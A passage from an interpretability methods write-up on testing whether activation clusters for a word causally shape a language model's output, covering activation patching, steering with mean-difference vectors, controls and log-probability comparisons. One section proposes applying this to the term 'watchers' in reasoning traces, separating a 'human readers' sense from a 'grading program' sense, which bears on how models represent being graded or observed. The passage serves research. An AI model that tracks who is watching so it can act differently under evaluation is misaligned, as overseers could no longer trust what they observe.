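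The experimenter should also test a learned vector in new contexts. *Putting Words in BERT's Mouth* (2021) uses "pseudoword" differently, for an input vector trained to represent one sense of an ambiguous word. Averages of vectors trained on separate sentences worked very poorly in new sentences, so the experimenter should train one vector on many examples together.

### Testing whether clusters matter to the model

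Clusters can reflect a real difference in the hidden states that doesn't affect what the model writes. An experimenter can test for an effect by changing the hidden state at the term and observing the output.

Park and colleagues did this with their rings and grids by changing the last word's hidden state only along the main components, to match the values of another word. On the ring, with three components changed, the model's top prediction was a neighbour of the other word 77% of the time, compared with 20% with no change and 17% with a random change. They describe the test as preliminary, and conclude that the components have some causal role but don't fully explain the predictions.

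*Belief or Circuitry?* (Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test to a word with two senses. Llama-3.1-8B was given a mixture of walks on a grid and walks on a ring, with the same 16 words placed on both. When the two kinds of walk were equally common, both layouts appeared in the hidden states, in directions at right angles to each other.

For the causal test, they used pairs of prompts that ended in the same word, one from a grid walk and one from a ring walk. They copied the final word's state from the grid prompt into the ring prompt and computed

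$$E = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{ring}}}{\Delta_{\text{grid}} - \Delta_{\text{ring}}}$$

where each $\Delta$ is how strongly the model prefers the word's grid neighbours to its ring neighbours. $E$ is 0 if the copied state changes nothing and 1 if the preference transfers completely. It was close to 1 in late layers, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. After the last layer, the prediction depends only on the state at the final token, so copying that state transfers the prediction whatever the state represents. The same caution applies to Scott and colleagues' swaps of ambiguous words in late layers.

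In a second, more informative intervention, Kowalyshyn and colleagues computed the average difference between grid states and ring states and added a multiple of it to new ring prompts. This moved the preference about 45% of the way to the grid, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. Adding a random vector of the same length or a difference computed from shuffled labels had almost no effect.

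An analyst could use the same design for "watchers". Suppose the word's activations in half of the traces form two clusters, one apparently about people and the other about programs. In the other half, the analyst takes occurrences that belong to the people cluster, adds the program centre minus the people centre to their activations, and lets the model continue. Readers who don't know which traces were changed then judge whether "watchers" refers to people or to a program in each continuation. Besides random and shuffled vectors, the controls should include a word such as "result", because a vector that represents only the kind of task could also change the continuation.

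If nothing changes, the clusters may still matter, because later tokens can recover the term's meaning by attending to the unchanged passages before it. Changing the state at every occurrence of the term in the trace would make the test stronger.

Substituting words needs only the model's probabilities. The analyst replaces the term at occurrence $i$ with each of two definitions and compares how likely the model finds the text it actually wrote next:

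$$G_i = \log p(y_i \mid \text{"human readers"}) - \log p(y_i \mid \text{"grading program"})$$

where $y_i$ is the text up to the next use of the term. If $G_i$ is mostly positive in one cluster and mostly negative in the other, the clusters match a difference that affects what the model writes. If it is similar in both, the clusters may follow something else or the definitions may be wrong. The analyst should write the definitions from one half of the traces and compute $G_i$ on the other.

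In every experiment so far, researchers defined the groups in advance, and none intervened on clusters that an algorithm had found among a term's occurrences. "Decode" in the QwQ traces would be an easy place to start. An analyst could cluster its occurrences without using the labels, move its vector from one cluster to the other, and see whether the model then applies the rules for unstacking where it should pick up a block.
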